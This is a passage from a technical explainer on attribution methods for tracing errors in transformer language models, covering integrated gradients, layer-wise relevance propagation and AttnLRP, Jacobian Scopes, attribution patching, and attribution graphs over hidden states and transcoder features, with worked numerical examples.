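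Liu and colleagues examined how token influence changes along the line from a zero baseline to the actual input in Llama-3.2, a family of small open-weight models from Meta. In one example, the model predicted the word "liberal" to describe a person, and the gradient norm was largest for "Columbia". Integrated gradients gave much more weight to the first tokens of the prompt. About 1 percent of the way along the line, almost all the influence was on the earliest positions, and it fell off roughly exponentially after them. The researchers attribute this to the attention sink, the tendency of language models to put a large share of attention on the first tokens regardless of their meaning. Further along, function words such as "and" often scored highest.

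The gradients near the baseline were also very large, so they dominated the average. Normalisation is probably part of the reason. It divides a vector by its own size, so its output is about a hundred times as sensitive to a fixed change when the vector is a hundredth as long. The calculation used 100 points, so it took about 100 times as much compute as a single gradient. The complaint that it obscured "Columbia" assumes that "Columbia" was the decisive word, which this example doesn't test. But the behaviour near the baseline is a problem either way, because it comes from inputs that nobody asked the model about.

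The model also produces an output for the baseline, and the scores add up only to the difference between that output and the output for the real prompt. If the model favours "Florida" by 0.4 on the blank input and by 1 on the real prompt, the scores add up to 0.6, and the other 0.4 is not assigned to any word in the prompt. This is reasonable if the model generally leans towards "Florida", but a different baseline would give a different total. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) left integrated gradients out of their comparison in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* partly for this reason. When tracing an error, we usually don't know the right attribution in advance, so we have nothing to tune the baseline against.

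### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), developed in 2015 for image classifiers, needs no path. It starts with the value of $\Delta$ at the output and passes it back one layer at a time, dividing each number's share among the numbers that produced it. These shares are the *relevance* scores. If no relevance is lost, the scores at every layer add up to $\Delta$, a property called *conservation*. With $\Delta = 1$, a relevance of 0.3 for "Tampa" would then mean that the word accounts for 30 percent of the preference for "Florida".

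The basic rule applies to linear layers, where each output is a weighted sum $z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j$. Each input receives relevance in proportion to what it added to the sum:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon}\, R_j$$

The small number $\varepsilon$, which takes the sign of $z_j$, prevents division by zero and gives this *ε-rule* its name. If two inputs add 3 and −1 to an output of 2, and that output has a relevance of 1, the inputs receive relevances of 1.5 and −0.5. The scores become large when large terms nearly cancel. If the inputs instead add 101 and −100 to an output of 1 with the same relevance, they receive 101 and −100. These scores still sum to the output's relevance, but they are hard to read as shares of responsibility.

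The constant $b_j$, called a bias, also receives a share of the relevance, so LRP doesn't automatically solve the saturation problem. Sundararajan and colleagues credit LRP with avoiding the problem by using a baseline, but the ε-rule, now usual for language models, gives $x$ a score of 0 in their example. At $x = 2$ the term $\max(0, 1-x)$ is 0, so the constant 1 receives all the relevance.

Their main objection to LRP is that it can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. For example, a step might compute $x + 1$ at $x = 2$, with an output relevance of 3. If we treat the step as a linear layer with a bias, $x$ receives 2 and the bias receives 1. If we treat it as an activation function with one input, $x$ receives all 3. Someone debugging a particular model may want scores that depend on how it computes its answer, but part of the difference here comes only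 from how we chose to describe the step.

### AttnLRP, one operation at a time

The original LRP had no suitable rules for the softmax in attention, products of two activations, or normalisation, all of which transformers use. AttnLRP, by Achtibat and colleagues, adds rules for all three. Tan and colleagues use AttnLRP to trace failures on their four benchmarks.

In an invented example, an attention head at the final position of the Tampa prompt gives a weight of 0.75 to "Tampa" and 0.25 to "capital". From each position, it takes a transformed copy of the vector there, called a value. For simplicity, each value is a single number, 4 for "Tampa" and −4 for "capital". The output is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × (−4) = 2, and we want to pass back a relevance of 1.

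The sum is linear, so the ε-rule applies first. "Tampa" added 3 and "capital" added −1, which gives them relevances of 1.5 and −0.5. Each term in the sum is a product of a weight and a value. AttnLRP splits the term's relevance equally between these two factors, because setting either one to zero removes the whole product. The weight on "Tampa" and the value at "Tampa" therefore receive 0.75 each. Ordinary gradient × input would give each factor the full amount, which would double the total.

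The value's half continues through linear layers to the hidden state at "Tampa". The weight's half goes back through the softmax, which turned a list of raw attention scores $a_i$ into weights $s_i$. Here AttnLRP uses the ordinary derivative, and the rule is

$$R(a_i) = a_i\Big(R(s_i) - s_i\sum_j R(s_j)\Big)$$

Raw scores of 1.1 and 0 would produce the weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The weights' relevances are 0.75 and −0.25, which add up to 0.5. The rule gives the first raw score a relevance of 1.1 × (0.75 − 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.41 and the second a relevance of 0, so the total falls from 0.5 to 0.41.

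Achtibat and colleagues accept this loss of relevance. A softmax outputs equal weights even when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output doesn't come from its inputs. The missing relevance belongs to that constant part, much as it would to a bias.

The raw score of 1.1 is the dot product of a *query*, computed from the current position, and a *key*, computed from "Tampa". AttnLRP divides the score's relevance among the products that make up the dot product and again gives half to each factor, so the query and the key each get about 0.21. The word "is", where the model makes its prediction, therefore gets some credit for directing attention to "Tampa", as do any earlier words that shaped the vector at that position.

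In the feed-forward sublayer, an activation function has one input and one output, so AttnLRP passes the relevance through unchanged. In Llama 2 and many later models, this sublayer also multiplies the function's output by a second set of activations, and the half-and-half rule applies there too.

Normalisation needs its own rule because with the ordinary derivative, nearly all the relevance would disappear at every normalisation step. For example, RMSNorm without its learned scale divides both numbers in the vector (3, 4) by their root mean square, 3.54, so the first output is 0.85. Gradient × input gives the two inputs scores of 0.54 and −0.54 for that output, which add up to 0. The scores cancel because scaling both inputs by the same factor leaves the output unchanged.

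AttnLRP treats the divisor as a constant. The first input then receives the full 0.85 and the second receives 0, which preserves the total. But the rule ignores any effect an input has through the divisor. It gives the 4 a relevance of 0, even though replacing the 4 with a 0 would lower the divisor to 2.12 and raise the first output from 0.85 to 1.41.

### The same rules as one backward pass

LXT, the library that Achtibat and colleagues released, can apply these rules explicitly at every layer, but its documentation describes this version as slow. A shortcut is to change the derivatives at a few operations, run an ordinary backward pass, and multiply the resulting gradient by the input.

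To see why this works, suppose that at the output of a linear layer the relevance already equals gradient times value, $R_j = g_j z_j$. Backpropagation gives each input the gradient $g_i = \sum_j w_{ij} g_j$. Multiply by $x_i$ and substitute $g_j = R_j / z_j$:

$$x_i g_i = \sum_j x_i w_{ij} g_j = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j} R_j$$

This is the ε-rule with $\varepsilon = 0$. The assumption holds at the top, where the gradient of $\Delta$ with respect to itself is 1, so gradient times value is $\Delta$. It therefore holds all the way down to the input if every other operation preserves it. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* has a proof for each of the operations below.

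| Operation | Where the relevance goes | Change to the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer or addition | To each input in proportion to what it added | None |
| Activation function $g(z)$ | All to its one input | Use $g(z)/z$ instead of the slope |
| Product of two activations | Half to each factor | Halve both gradients |
| Softmax | Gradient × input | None |
| Normalisation | As if the divisor were fixed | Hold the divisor constant |

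SiLU, an activation function common in current models, turns an input of 1 into about 0.73. Its slope there is 0.93, so ordinary gradient × input would credit the input with 0.93, which is more than the whole output. Replacing the slope with the ratio 0.73/1 credits the input with exactly 0.73. None of these changes affects the forward pass. In PyTorch, a programmer makes most of them by marking a number to be treated as a constant when the software takes derivatives.

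We can test the modified gradient on the one-number model from earlier, with $h_1 = h_0 + 0.1h_0^2$ and $\Delta = 3h_1$. At $h_0 = 2$, ordinary gradient times value was 8.4, while $\Delta$ was 7.2. If we treat $0.1h_0^2$ as an activation function, we replace its slope of 0.4 with the ratio of its output to its input, which is 0.2. The modified gradient is then 3 × 1.2 = 3.6, and multiplying by 2 gives 7.2. This equals the drop in $\Delta$ when $h_0$ is set to zero, but only because $\Delta$ is 0 at $h_0 = 0$.

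In timings by Arras and colleagues, the shortcut made AttnLRP 1.5 to 2 times as fast as LXT. It also removes the need for $\varepsilon$, because the calculation no longer divides by $z_j$.

Tan and colleagues run this modified backward pass from the logit difference. For each token, they add up the products over all the numbers in its embedding to get one signed score. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies the same calculation to forecasting models, but averages the absolute scores over many inputs to estimate which variables influence a forecast. This helps find connections, but the average no longer shows whether each influence is positive or negative.

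### CP-LRP and the missing relevance

AttnLRP grew out of a simpler method, now usually called CP-LRP (for "conservative propagation"). *XAI for Transformers* (2022) introduced it after identifying attention heads and LayerNorm as the main reasons gradient-based explanations of transformers were unreliable. CP-LRP holds the normalisation divisor constant, as AttnLRP later did, but it also holds the attention weights constant. In the invented head, the value at "Tampa" would receive the whole 1.5 and the value at "capital" −0.5, and nothing would reach the softmax, the queries or the keys.

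This preserves the total but leaves out every effect a word has by changing where heads attend. If "capital" matters in the Tampa prompt mainly because it makes a head attend to one position instead of another, CP-LRP gives it no credit for that effect. Similarly, if an error arises because a head attends to the wrong position, CP-LRP shows what the head copied from there but not why it attended there.

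Achtibat and colleagues tested two rules from earlier research that send relevance through the softmax and conserve its total. They asked Llama 2-7B what height climbers reached on Mount Everest in 1922, and the model correctly continued "8," with "3". Under the two conserving rules, relevance scores reached about $\pm 10^{15}$ and the heatmaps looked like random noise. With AttnLRP and CP-LRP, the scores lay between −4 and 4.

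The explosion happens because a raw attention score of zero can still produce a positive weight, so a conserving rule can assign relevance to that score. At the next step back, the ε-rule divides this relevance by the tiny $\varepsilon$, because the score is zero. A softmax rule that doesn't conserve all the relevance avoids this.

In the same example, AttnLRP gave its highest score to the correct number in the text, while CP-LRP assigned much of its relevance to the start-of-sequence marker and to unrelated words such as "attracts". A single heatmap is weak evidence, but AttnLRP also did better than CP-LRP in most of the broader tests by Achtibat and colleagues and by Arras and colleagues, with GPT-2 as an exception.

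Biases absorb relevance in both methods. Ferrando and colleagues note that Llama and several other recent models leave them out, so in these models AttnLRP loses part of the total mainly at the softmax. Conservation may also fail because, according to *Revisiting LRP*, existing versions of LRP for transformers ignore positional encoding, the information about where each token stands in the text. An AttnLRP score of 0.3 with $\Delta = 1$ therefore can't be read strictly as 30 percent of the preference for the error, though its sign and its rank among the other tokens may still be informative.

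### Jacobian Scopes

All these methods need a chosen output token, and usually a contrast token as well. Liu and colleagues wanted scores for cases where no single token is the obvious one to choose. Let $y$ be the final vector after the last normalisation and $J_t$ the Jacobian that relates a small change in the embedding of token $t$ to the change in $y$. Computing the full Jacobian would take one backward pass for each of the thousands of numbers in $y$. They pick one direction $v$ in the space of final vectors instead and score each token by

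$$\|v^\top J_t\|$$

This takes a single backward pass, which in one of the paper's examples added 0.027 seconds to a forward pass of 0.069 seconds. The three "scopes" differ only in the choice of $v$.

*Semantic Scope* uses the unembedding column of a chosen token, so it differentiates that token's logit. This makes it the same as the older gradient norm.

*Fisher Scope* covers the whole next-token distribution. It uses the direction in which a small move of $y$ changes the distribution most, which is the leading eigenvector of the Fisher information matrix

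$$F = \sum_v p_v (w_v - \bar w)(w_v - \bar w)^\top, \qquad \bar w = \sum_v p_v w_v$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$ and $w_v$ is its unembedding column. In other words, it finds the direction along which the columns of the likely tokens are most spread out. If only "Florida" and "Tallahassee" had any probability, that direction would be exactly $w_{\text{Florida}} - w_{\text{Tallahassee}}$, and Fisher Scope would rank the words of the prompt by the gradient norm of the logit difference. With many plausible tokens, it follows the main difference among them, which need not be the difference between the wrong answer and the right one.

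*Temperature Scope* differentiates the length of $y$, which Liu and colleagues treat as the model's confidence. Lengthening $y$ without changing its direction multiplies every logit by the same factor, which makes the distribution more sharply peaked. The direction of $y$ also affects how peaked the distribution is. In models like those in the study, RMSNorm gives the vector a fixed length and then applies a learned scale, so the length of $y$ varies only because of that scale.

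The case studies, on Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, show what each scope picks out:

- With Semantic Scope, the prediction "liberal" depended most on "Columbia", and "conservative" depended most on "the South". The researchers take this as a sign of possible political bias. In an instruction to the model, "truthful" depended most on "deceive" and "nice" on "argue". In a detective story of about 50 tokens, with a cleaver, a shovel and a screwdriver as possible murder weapons, the method linked each suspect to the matching clue.
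- Fisher Scope traced the translation of Dante's *Inferno* into English. The word "world" depended mainly on its Italian counterpart, "mondo". For a phrase with no word-for-word translation, the model spread its probability over several wordings, and the influence was spread over several source words.
- For Temperature Scope, the prompts were series of two-digit numbers. When the numbers came from a chaotic but patterned system, the model's confidence depended on earlier stretches that resembled the most recent one. When they came from a random walk, it depended mostly on recent numbers, apart from some high scores at the start that the researchers attribute to the attention sink.

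In the first group, "deceive" strongly influences the logit of "truthful", but the score has no sign, so it doesn't show whether "deceive" raises or lowers that logit. In these case studies, the researchers judged the highlighted words by whether they made sense, and didn't change them to see what the model would do. They did blank out high-scoring tokens in separate tests, where Fisher Scope narrowly beat gradient × input on all six models.

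The main advantage of Fisher and Temperature Scopes for tracing errors is that they need neither an error token nor a contrast token. They could therefore give some information about the many failures that Tan and colleagues had to exclude for lack of a usable contrast. But they would show only which words the model's prediction or confidence is sensitive to. A signed score on the logit difference is still better for finding what favoured the wrong answer over the right one.

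| Method | Forward and backward passes | Signed? | Known weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (including Semantic Scope) | 1 of each | No | Measures only sensitivity; zero under saturation |
| Gradient × input | 1 of each | Yes | Noisy; extrapolates a local slope; zero under saturation |
| Integrated gradients | Usually 20 to 300 of each | Yes | Depends on a baseline; passes through inputs that aren't text |
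| CP-LRP | 1 of each, modified | Yes | Ignores how words steer attention |
| AttnLRP | 1 of each, modified | Yes | Loses relevance at the softmax; ignores effects through the normalisation divisor |
| Fisher and Temperature Scopes | 1 of each, plus an eigenvector for Fisher | No | Local; not tied to the choice between the wrong and right tokens |

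## How do gradients divide responsibility among layers?

The backward pass that scores the prompt also computes a gradient at every hidden state. Adding up each layer's scores and picking the largest total does not reliably identify the layer responsible for an error, because layers run one after another and everything the prompt contributes to the output passes through all of them. The words of a prompt can share responsibility because they sit side by side.

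In an invented model, the residual stream is a single number that starts at $x = 1$. Block 1 adds 1 times its input, which brings the stream to 2. Block 2 adds −0.75 times its input, or −1.5, which leaves an output of 0.5. This output is the logit difference $\Delta$, and a positive value means the model writes "Florida" instead of "Tallahassee".

| Stage | Value | Gradient of $\Delta$ | Gradient × value |
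|---|---|---|---|
| Before block 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Between the blocks | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| After block 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The score is the same at every stage. If a transformer conserves relevance, the total relevance over all token positions is also the same after layer 3 as after layer 30, so it can't be used to single out a layer. Layers differ in what they add to the residual stream and in how they move relevance between positions.

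Activation patching has the same problem. Suppose the model gets the Tampa question wrong but the Miami question right, and the two prompts have the same number of tokens. If we copy one layer's hidden states at every position from the Miami run into the Tampa run, we get exactly the Miami output, whichever layer we choose, because those states are the only input to the later layers.

When a layer's total does differ from its neighbours', the method may be the reason. With ordinary gradient × input, the scores of the last hidden state add up to almost zero because the final normalisation removes nearly all the relevance, so a chart of layer totals would make the last layer look irrelevant. According to *XAI for Transformers*, a LayerNorm preserves a share of the relevance equal to $\varepsilon/(\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x])$, where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division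 by zero. With a variance of 1 and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.00001, that share is about one part in 100,000.

The score at a single position can change greatly from layer to layer. Tan and colleagues tracked the score at the position where the model makes its prediction across 57 failures. In Qwen3-0.6B, it averaged 0.66 at the embedding and 18.85 after the last layer. They took this rise as confirmation that the layers progressively amplify the logit difference. However, only this position feeds the logits, so all the relevance has to be there by the end. Its score could rise steeply even if relevance were perfectly conserved and the layers only moved information there from other words.

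### Direct contribution and total effect

Another approach is to score what each block adds. The invented model's output is the starting value plus the two blocks' additions, 1 + 1 − 1.5, so the *direct contribution* of block 1 is +1. But block 2 subtracts three quarters of what block 1 adds, so the *total effect* of block 1 is only +0.25. The gradient includes this subtraction. Raising block 1's output by a small amount raises $\Delta$ by a quarter of that amount, so the gradient is 0.25. Multiplying it by block 1's output of 1 gives the total effect, 0.25.

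We can check this by removing block 1. Block 2 then receives 1 instead of 2 and subtracts 0.75, so the output falls by 0.25, from 0.5 to 0.25.

| Part | Direct contribution | Gradient × value | Fall in $\Delta$ when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Block 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Block 2 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

Direct contributions add up to $\Delta$, but total effects don't, because they overlap. Here they sum to −0.75. The starting value's total effect of 0.5, for example, already includes its effect through the two blocks. A total effect is therefore a prediction about an intervention, not a share of the output.

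In a transformer, researchers call the first of these measures *direct logit attribution*. The final vector is a sum of the token's embedding and every sublayer's output at the last position. If $o_c$ is the output of component $c$ there, and $\sigma$ is the divisor in the final normalisation, held constant, its direct contribution to the logit difference is

$$\frac{o_c}{\sigma} \cdot (w_{\text{Florida}} - w_{\text{Tallahassee}})$$

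with any learned scale included in the $w$ vectors. This needs no backward pass. Ferrando and colleagues show that the same sum also splits into individual attention heads, individual neurons, and even the part of a head's output that came from one earlier word.

The formula covers only what a component writes at the last position. If layer 5 writes something about Florida at the word "Tampa" and a head in layer 20 copies it to the end, the formula assigns all the direct credit to the head and none to layer 5. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) measured direct and total effects by disabling layers one at a time. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, while very late layers had only a direct effect because few layers come after them.

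Direct contribution also corresponds to an intervention, though an unusual one. If we remove block 1 but force block 2 to keep subtracting 1.5, the output falls by 1, from 0.5 to −0.5, and the model would write "Tallahassee". This is an example of path patching, which changes what a component sends along one route and leaves its other routes alone. If we instead delete block 1 and let block 2 respond, $\Delta$ is still positive and the error remains.

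Real models contain parts that behave like block 2. *The Hydra Effect* describes feed-forward sublayers that erase part of what earlier layers wrote, and erase less when there is less to erase. At layer 23 of a 32-layer model, almost all of the response to a disabled layer came from these sublayers. Normalisation causes a similar response, because removing a component changes the divisor for everything left in the stream. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) estimates that normalisation offsets around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average. In some cases, setting a head's output to zero raised the logit difference that the head had directly supported.

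### Attribution patching

Deleting a component is only one possible intervention. Activation patching replaces its output with the one from a reference run, such as the Miami prompt. If $a$ is an activation in the failing run, $a'$ is the matching activation in the reference run and $\Delta(a)$ is the logit difference as a function of that activation, the true effect of the patch is $\Delta(a') - \Delta(a)$. *Attribution patching* estimates it from the gradient in the failing run:

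$$\Delta(a') - \Delta(a) \approx (a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial a}$$

A negative score means the reference activation would reduce the preference for "Florida". When the reference is zero, the score equals gradient × input with the sign reversed.

In the one-number model from the first section, $h_0 = 2$ and $\Delta = 7.2$. If $h_0$ is 1 in the reference run, patching it in gives $\Delta = 3.3$, a change of −3.9. The gradient was 4.2, so the estimated change is (1 − 2) × 4.2 = −4.2. This is within 0.3 of the actual change, and the gap comes entirely from the curve's quadratic term. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) finds that a quadratic term also dominates the error in language models.

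The estimate takes less computation than exact patching, which needs an extra run for every activation it tests. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations when the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla processes 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching scores all of them with two forward passes, one for each prompt, and one backward pass.

Kramár and colleagues rank the components by these estimated effects, then patch them one at a time from the top of the list to measure their actual effects. This filters out components that only look important, but it can miss an important one that the estimate ranked near the bottom. To study a behaviour over many pairs of prompts, they average the absolute scores so that a component's opposite effects on two pairs don't cancel out. For a single error, we'd keep the sign to see which components favoured the wrong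 answer.

The method also works for the connections between components. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) estimates the effect of changing each connection separately, again using two forward passes and one backward pass in total. With zero as the reference, block 1 in the invented model has an effect of +1 through its connection to the output and −0.75 through its connection to block 2. Its total effect is only 0.25 because these two effects mostly cancel.

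All of this requires a suitable reference prompt. The invented Tampa question has an obvious one, but Tan and colleagues point out that matching prompts are often hard to construct for real failures. A 12,000-token agent task that went wrong, for example, would need a reference prompt that matches it token for token. Tan and colleagues therefore contrast two output tokens on a single prompt.

### Gradients of the weights

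So far we have taken gradients with respect to activations. We can also take the gradient of $\Delta$, or of the training loss, with respect to each layer's weights and compare the norms across layers. A bar chart of these norms is hard to interpret as a ranking of the layers by responsibility.

In the invented model, the two blocks have weights $a = 1$ and $b = -0.75$. The output is $x(1+a)(1+b)$, so its derivative is 0.25 with respect to $a$ and 2 with respect to $b$. A small change to block 2's weight therefore moves the output eight times as far as the same change to block 1's. As with activations, these derivatives measure sensitivity, not contribution. Multiplying each derivative by its weight gives 0.25 and −1.5, the total effects found earlier.

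Real layers have matrices instead of single weights. If a matrix receives the vector $x_i$ at position $i$, and $g_i$ is the gradient at its output there, the gradient of the matrix is

$$\sum_i g_i x_i^{\top}$$

At a single position $i$, the norm of a weight matrix's gradient is $\|g_i\|\,\|x_i\|$, where $x_i$ is the matrix's input and $g_i$ is the gradient with respect to the matrix's output. The norm can therefore be large because the model's output is sensitive to the matrix's output or because the matrix's input is large. With several positions, terms of opposite sign can cancel, so a layer that matters at two positions may still have a small gradient.

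Bigger matrices also tend to have bigger gradient norms. If $n$ entries each have a gradient of size $r$, the norm is $r\sqrt{n}$, so a matrix with four times as many entries has twice the norm even though no single entry matters more. Dividing by $\sqrt{n}$ corrects for this.

Normalisation is harder to correct for. LayerNorm and RMSNorm multiply the vector by a learned scale before the next matrix is applied, and Ferrando and colleagues note that this scale can be folded into that matrix without changing what the model computes. Suppose one model has a scale of 2 and a weight of 1, and another has a scale of 1 and a weight of 2. Both multiply their input by 2, but the derivative with respect to the weight is twice as large in the first model. Part of the difference between two layers' gradient norms may therefore come only from how training split a factor between the scale and the matrix.

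A layer's depth probably also affects the size of its gradient. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports that in many models the size of the residual stream vector grows exponentially from layer to layer. Each sublayer divides its input by the size of the stream at that point, so an addition of a given size changes the next sublayer's input more where the stream is still small. Other things being equal, we expect early layers to have larger gradients than late ones on all kinds of prompts, including those the model gets right.

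A safer approach would be to compare a layer with itself, dividing its gradient norm on the failing prompt by its typical norm on similar prompts that the model answers correctly. This largely cancels the effects of size and scale. The ratio still has no sign, so it can't distinguish a layer that caused the error from one that worked against it. It also doesn't establish whether the layer is worth retraining.

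### An attribution graph over hidden states

The state at "Tampa" scores highly after layer 5 and the state at "is" scores highly after layer 20, but these scores don't show whether the first state contributed to the second. Tan and colleagues trace such connections with an *attribution graph*, which has a node for each token position at each layer and edges that show how much relevance passes from a state in one layer to a state in a later one.

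The program computes the node scores by applying the modified backward pass from the previous section to every hidden state instead of only the embeddings. It also stores the gradient $g_j^t$ at every position $j$ and layer $t$.

Each edge needs a second backward pass, this time from a hidden state in the middle of the network. As the starting number, they use the dot product of the state with its own stored gradient, treating the gradient as a constant. That number equals the node's score. They propagate it back to an earlier layer $s$ and multiply by the states there:

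$$A_{j,i} = h_i^s \cdot \frac{\partial\,(h_j^t \cdot g_j^t)}{\partial h_i^s}$$

This is the relevance that position $i$ in the earlier layer passes to position $j$ in the later one.

Suppose there are only two positions, with one number each. Before a layer, the value is 2 at "Tampa" and 1 at "is". The layer leaves the value at "Tampa" unchanged and adds half of it to the value at "is", which becomes 2. The stored gradients after the layer are 0.25 at "Tampa" and 0.5 at "is", so the node scores there are 0.5 and 1.

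To find the edges into the later "is", we multiply its value by 0.5 and take the gradient of the product with respect to the layer's inputs. The gradient is 0.5 for the earlier "is" and 0.25 for the earlier "Tampa". Multiplying these gradients by the tokens' values, 1 and 2, gives two edges of 0.5 each. The later "Tampa" has one incoming edge, also 0.5, from its own earlier state.

| Earlier state | Edge to later "Tampa" | Edge to later "is" | Earlier node score |
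|---|---|---|---|
| "Tampa" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| "is" | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Later node score** | 0.5 | 1 | $\Delta$ = 1.5 |

The total is 1.5 both before and after the layer. The layer moves a third of the logit difference from "Tampa" to "is", as the edge between the two words shows.

By the chain rule, the edges leaving an earlier state add up to its score, as long as we compute all of them. The edges arriving at a later state add up to its score only if the layer conserves relevance, and AttnLRP conserves it only approximately. In a real graph, the incoming edges may therefore not account for all of a node's score.

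The simplest way to compute the edges takes one backward pass for every state in the later layer, or 1,500 passes per pair of layers for a 1,500-token prompt. Graphics processors normally handle several prompts at once, so Tan and colleagues reduce the number of passes by filling a batch with identical copies of the earlier layer's states and starting the backward pass from a different position in each copy. The copies don't affect one another, so a batch of 16 gives the incoming edges of 16 states in a single pass.

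They timed this on one Nvidia A100 processor with Qwen3-0.6B:

| Prompt length in tokens | 1 state per pass | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 0.26 s | 0.08 s | 0.05 s | 0.02 s |
| 252 | 1.26 s | 0.25 s | 0.14 s | 0.09 s |
| 754 | 2.63 s | 1.02 s | 0.77 s | 0.63 s |
| 1,508 | 6.23 s | 3.08 s | 2.67 s | 3.45 s |

Batching made the calculation 13 times as fast for the shortest prompt but only about twice as fast for the longest, where 16 states per pass took longer than 8. Memory use on the longest prompt rose from 89 to 1,290 megabytes. With 8 states per pass, a prompt of that length took 10 seconds on the 4-billion-parameter model and 13.3 seconds on the 8-billion-parameter model.

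Tan and colleagues don't state whether these times cover one pair of layers or a whole graph. If they cover one pair, a full graph of the 28-layer Qwen3-0.6B would take about 75 seconds at 1,508 tokens, which is still practical. The longest prompt in the test is about an eighth as long as the average GAIA2 prompt.

The unpruned graph is too dense to read, so pruning first removes every node with an absolute score below 0.01. Then, for each pair of layers, it keeps the largest edges by absolute size until they make up 85 percent of that pair's total. Treating each pair separately prevents layers with large scores from crowding out the others. Finally, pruning removes anything that has no path to the last position in the last layer, where the model makes its prediction.

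The 85 percent applies to one step, and a route from the prompt to the output has 28 steps. A route of strong edges survives intact. But if an influence spread over many weak edges lost 15 percent at every step, only about 1 percent of it would remain, so the pruned graph captures errors with a few strong sources better than errors with many weak ones. Summing over a whole hidden state can also hide influences that cancel out. If some numbers in a state push the output strongly towards "Florida" and others push it equally strongly towards "Tallahassee", the state has a score near zero, and the first pruning step removes it.

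### Graphs over learned features

A node in such a graph shows where relevance went but little about what information the node carried. Another kind of attribution graph tries to show that information by using *features* as nodes. Features are learned patterns that ideally each respond to one concept, such as Texas or the first letter of an acronym.

The features come from a *transcoder*, a second network trained to imitate a feed-forward sublayer. It takes the sublayer's input $h$ and computes

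$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{o} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where $\hat{o}$ should match the sublayer's real output. The vector $z$ is very long, but training pushes nearly all its entries to zero, and each entry is one feature. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses transcoders with 163,840 features per layer for Qwen3 models. Researchers work out what a feature means by looking at the texts that activate it most.

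*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) introduced the basic procedure, which starts at a late feature, finds the earlier features that contributed to it, and repeats the search from those. Ameisen and colleagues extended this to complete graphs. For a given prompt, they replace the feed-forward sublayers with transcoders and add the transcoders' errors as constants. They also hold the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values from the original run. The resulting model gives exactly the same output as the original, but only on that prompt.

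With all of this fixed, every connection between two features is linear. For each feature in the graph, the program runs one backward pass, starting from the feature's row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, the pattern it detects. To get the edge from each earlier feature, it multiplies the gradient there by what that earlier feature wrote to the stream. No gradient flows through other features, so each edge is a direct effect, and a feature's input is the sum of its incoming edges (apart from constant biases). The error constants are also nodes, but they have no incoming edges, so a trace that reaches one stops there.

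For an output token, we start from its unembedding column minus the average column, which compares the token with the average rather than with another answer. Because the edges are linear, we could compare "Florida" with "Tallahassee" by subtracting the edges into "Tallahassee" from the edges into "Florida".

As in CP-LRP, fixing the attention weights means that a feature gets no credit for making a head attend to its position. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a model has to complete "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The word "National" has hardly any influence in the graph, and they suspect that it acts mainly by directing attention. Tan and colleagues build their graphs with AttnLRP, which does credit such effects, so their graphs can in principle include the cause of an error in which the model attended to the wrong word.

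Feature graphs also need heavy pruning, and the usual method discards the signs. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and divide each by the total arriving at the same node, which gives a matrix $A$ of shares. A feature's influence on another is its share summed over routes of every length:

$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Pruning keeps the nodes that account for 80 percent of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for 98 percent of the remaining influence. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes.

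Without signs, effects that cancel in the model add up in the graph. If we treat the invented two-block model this way, block 1 supplies 29 percent of what arrives at the output and half of what arrives at block 2. Block 2 supplies 43 percent of what arrives at the output. This gives block 1 an influence of 0.5 and block 2 an influence of 0.43. Yet removing block 1 changes the output by only 0.25, while removing block 2 changes it by 1.5. In a test on 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing it. The measure is therefore useful for deciding what to keep, but not for predicting what a repair would do.

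Once the transcoders exist, building a graph is fairly quick. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports times from seconds for Qwen3-0.6B to a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter model, after limiting each graph to the 7,500 most influential features. Training the transcoders takes much longer. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on an Nvidia H100 processor for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and about 3,800 hours for the 9-billion-parameter one. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, used feature graphs to detect wrong reasoning steps in Llama 3.1 8B, but consider the method too demanding to be a practical checker. A hidden-state graph requires no training and works on any model whose backward pass one can modify.

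The choice of transcoder affects the layer in which a computation appears. Ameisen and colleagues mostly use a *cross-layer* transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and can write to the output of that layer's feed-forward sublayer and all later ones. Because the stream keeps growing, a model has to amplify a piece of information repeatedly to keep it from fading. With a separate transcoder for each layer, each amplification can appear as a new feature, which spreads the same function over many layers of the graph. A cross-layer transcoder can merge these features into one at the layer where it first reads the information.

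## What have traces of real failures shown?

Tan and colleagues applied both kinds of trace, input scores and hidden-state attribution graphs, to failures that had a clear error token and a contrast token that would have corrected the response. For each failure, they coloured the prompt tokens by their AttnLRP scores, red if they supported the error token and blue if they supported the contrast token. Two people judged whether this heatmap explained the mistake. When it didn't, they examined the attribution graph.

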